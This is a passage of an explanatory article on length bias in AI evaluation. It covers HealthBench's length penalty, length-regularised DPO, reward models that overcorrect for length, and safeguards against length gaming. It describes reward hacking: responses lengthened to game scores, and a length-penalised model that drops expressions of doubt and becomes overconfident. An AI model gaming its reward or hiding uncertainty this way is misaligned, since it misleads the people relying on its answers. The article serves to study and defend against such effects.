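The published GPT-5.4 score rose because the penalty shrank by more than the rubric score fell. This calculation leaves out the rule that scores can't go below zero, which would cancel part of the penalty for some responses. Around 80 of the 525 responses scored zero in each version. Even if those responses were of average length and the penalty had no effect on them, the implied fall in the rubric score would still be about 0.03.

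The developers also attribute the gain mainly to the smaller penalty, but they argue that the cap didn't remove content the rubric rewards. Their evidence is that the number of responses scoring zero went from 83 to 80, which is weak because a response can lose several points without falling to zero. The lower Gemini score suggests that some of this content did disappear. All these changes are uncertain, since a single score has a standard error of about 0.023.

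A lower rubric score doesn't necessarily mean the new version is worse. At the reading speed that Cekini and colleagues predicted, 1,594 fewer characters save a clinician about a minute per answer, which may be worth a small loss of completeness. But HealthBench Professional's penalty came from an estimate of how scores change with verbosity, not from a judgement about the value of a clinician's time. Once developers tune a system to the adjusted score, they can raise the published score with any cut that loses less than 0.029 rubric points per 1,000 characters. The developers themselves warn that the penalty also applies to references, caveats and contraindications specific to the patient.

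### Reward models that penalise length too much

Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so it turns a reward model's score into a target. In 2024, two methods built a length correction into this process. ODIN, by Chen and colleagues, has a reward model predict both a response's length and its reward, and tries to separate the two. Park and colleagues extended the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO) with length-regularised DPO, which is the R-DPO that Meng and colleagues compared with SimPO.

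Length-regularised DPO follows from subtracting a fixed amount, $\alpha$, from the reward for every token. The predicted chance that a rater prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ becomes

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here $m$ is DPO's usual margin, which measures how far training has favoured $y_w$ over $y_l$, and $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. At the start of training, $m$ is zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, the formula already gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%, so the pair changes the model little. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the probability is only 27%, and the pair has about 2.7 times as much influence. The model therefore learns most from pairs where raters chose the shorter response.

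Later developers mostly curated their training data instead, and some of the resulting reward models appear to overcorrect for length. Fein and colleagues found signs of this using concise and wordy versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They paired each version with a wrong solution about as long as the concise one. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it is concise or wordy.

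The researchers also tested a fix. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over wordy solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and removed the part of the activity that lay along the resulting direction. The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct solution.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Wordy correct solution, after repair |
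|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa had the highest accuracy when the correct solution was wordy, at 83.7%, but it achieved this by scoring longer solutions higher. When the solutions were similar in length, it did no better than guessing. The four newer reward models lost 7.5 to 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution was wordy. The repair recovered most of this loss for three of them and changed their accuracy on concise solutions by less than a point.

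These results show that the newer reward models give lower rewards to wordy mathematics, but they don't show that data curation caused this, because the study didn't include matching models trained on uncurated data. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, Skywork-Llama-8B's rewards still rose with length (a correlation of 0.27), so the results don't establish a penalty on length in general. A developer who looked only at that correlation might strengthen the length correction and make the penalty on wordy mathematics worse.

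Reweighting the training data has a similar trade-off. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each preference pair affected a reward model's results on the benchmark RM-Bench, then retrained the model with new weights on the pairs. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where the wrong response was longer or more heavily formatted, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the correct response was. Part of the original 87.6% presumably came from a preference for that style, so not all of the fall is a loss of ability to judge correctness. Where the styles matched, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1%.

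Tuning the weights more closely to one debiased benchmark made the reward model worse on another. A second set of weights, tuned to finer divisions of RM-Bench, raised overall accuracy on that benchmark by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. The first set had lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by only 1.4 points.

### Shorter answers with new faults

A length correction can shorten responses and still make them worse in some other way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

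| Result after training | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the decline. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt add length and tend to lower reward model scores, so a model penalized for length drops them first. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ in larger systems.

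The same researchers retested the calibration method of Huang and colleagues by using calibrated rewards to pick the best of many responses. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models now tended to score shorter responses higher, and in three of them this length bias was stronger than the one they had before calibration, whatever its direction. A line fitted across prompts also reflects differences between the prompts, so subtracting it can overcorrect within each prompt. The length-controlled win rate of the selected responses fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on mathematics problems dropped by 3.6 points for one reward model.

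*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. The proof constructs four starting models for which the test results are identical but the outcomes of training differ. Evaluators therefore have to examine the responses a model writes after training on the corrected reward.

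### Safeguards

Dubois and colleagues found that penalising large length coefficients more than halved the adjusted win rate of truncated GPT-4 responses and had almost no effect on models whose responses had not been manipulated. But they tested only one attack, and the penalty also weakens the length correction for a model whose responses are always much longer than the baseline's.

A fixed reference length stops new entrants from changing everyone's adjusted scores, but it doesn't stop developers from tuning to the formula. In training, a separate reference length for each prompt can work better than a single one. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions and rewarded them for staying close to the length of a reference answer. The models' responses averaged about 1.0 times the reference length. Without this reward, responses grew to between 1.34 and 1.53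 times the reference length, and scores rose, which the researchers attribute to length gaming. The gains made with the length reward persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro regraded the responses. This method requires a reference answer of sensible length for every prompt.

Evaluators can also use a one-sided penalty, which would deduct points for long answers but, unlike HealthBench's formula, give no credit for short ones. The evidence for this penalty comes from hidden reasoning rather than visible answers. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), rewarding the shortest reasoning reduced its length to zero, and a two-sided rule lowered scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The developers adopted a one-sided penalty, which preserved quality according to their AI judge. Zhao and colleagues add a different rule that gives zero to any answer with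 a safety-critical error, however short, but a harmless answer with little content could still gain from being short.

Another approach uses quality to determine which responses training encourages, and length only to determine how strongly. Many training methods compare several responses to one prompt and encourage those with above-average rewards. Adding a bonus for brevity to the rewards also raises the average. If a response is 0.1 above average, gets no bonus, and the average bonus is 0.2, it ends up 0.1 below average and training discourages it. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that one existing method reversed whether training encouraged or discouraged a response in 11.7% of cases when rewards were graded, compared with 0.3% when they were pass or fail.

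Their alternative first identifies above-average responses by quality alone, then gives the shorter ones a limited bonus. With responses about 30% shorter (counting hidden reasoning) than those from training on quality alone, it kept 98% to 102% of the average quality gain, while two earlier methods kept 68% to 76%. However, on one of the three tests included in that average, every trained model scored below its starting point, with or without length control. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) similarly found that, for problems with checkable answers, rewarding brevity only in correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter responses than rewarding it in all answers.

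Publishing raw and adjusted scores together lets readers see the result of tuning, though it doesn't prevent it. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) prints both and states that training did not explicitly limit response length, so readers can see how much of the model's raw lead came with longer answers. MDIA's headline score rose by 0.011 despite an implied fall in its rubric score, which readers can work out only because the developers also published the mean lengths.

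Neither score would have revealed the overconfidence in the Llama experiment, so *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using the corrected reward to train models or select responses, starting from at least two unrelated models, and reporting changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness. The 30 published corrections it surveyed all lacked the results needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. In five of them, including length-regularised DPO, true quality fell in at least one setting. Even all the recommended checks together can detect only the side effects that researchers choose to measure.
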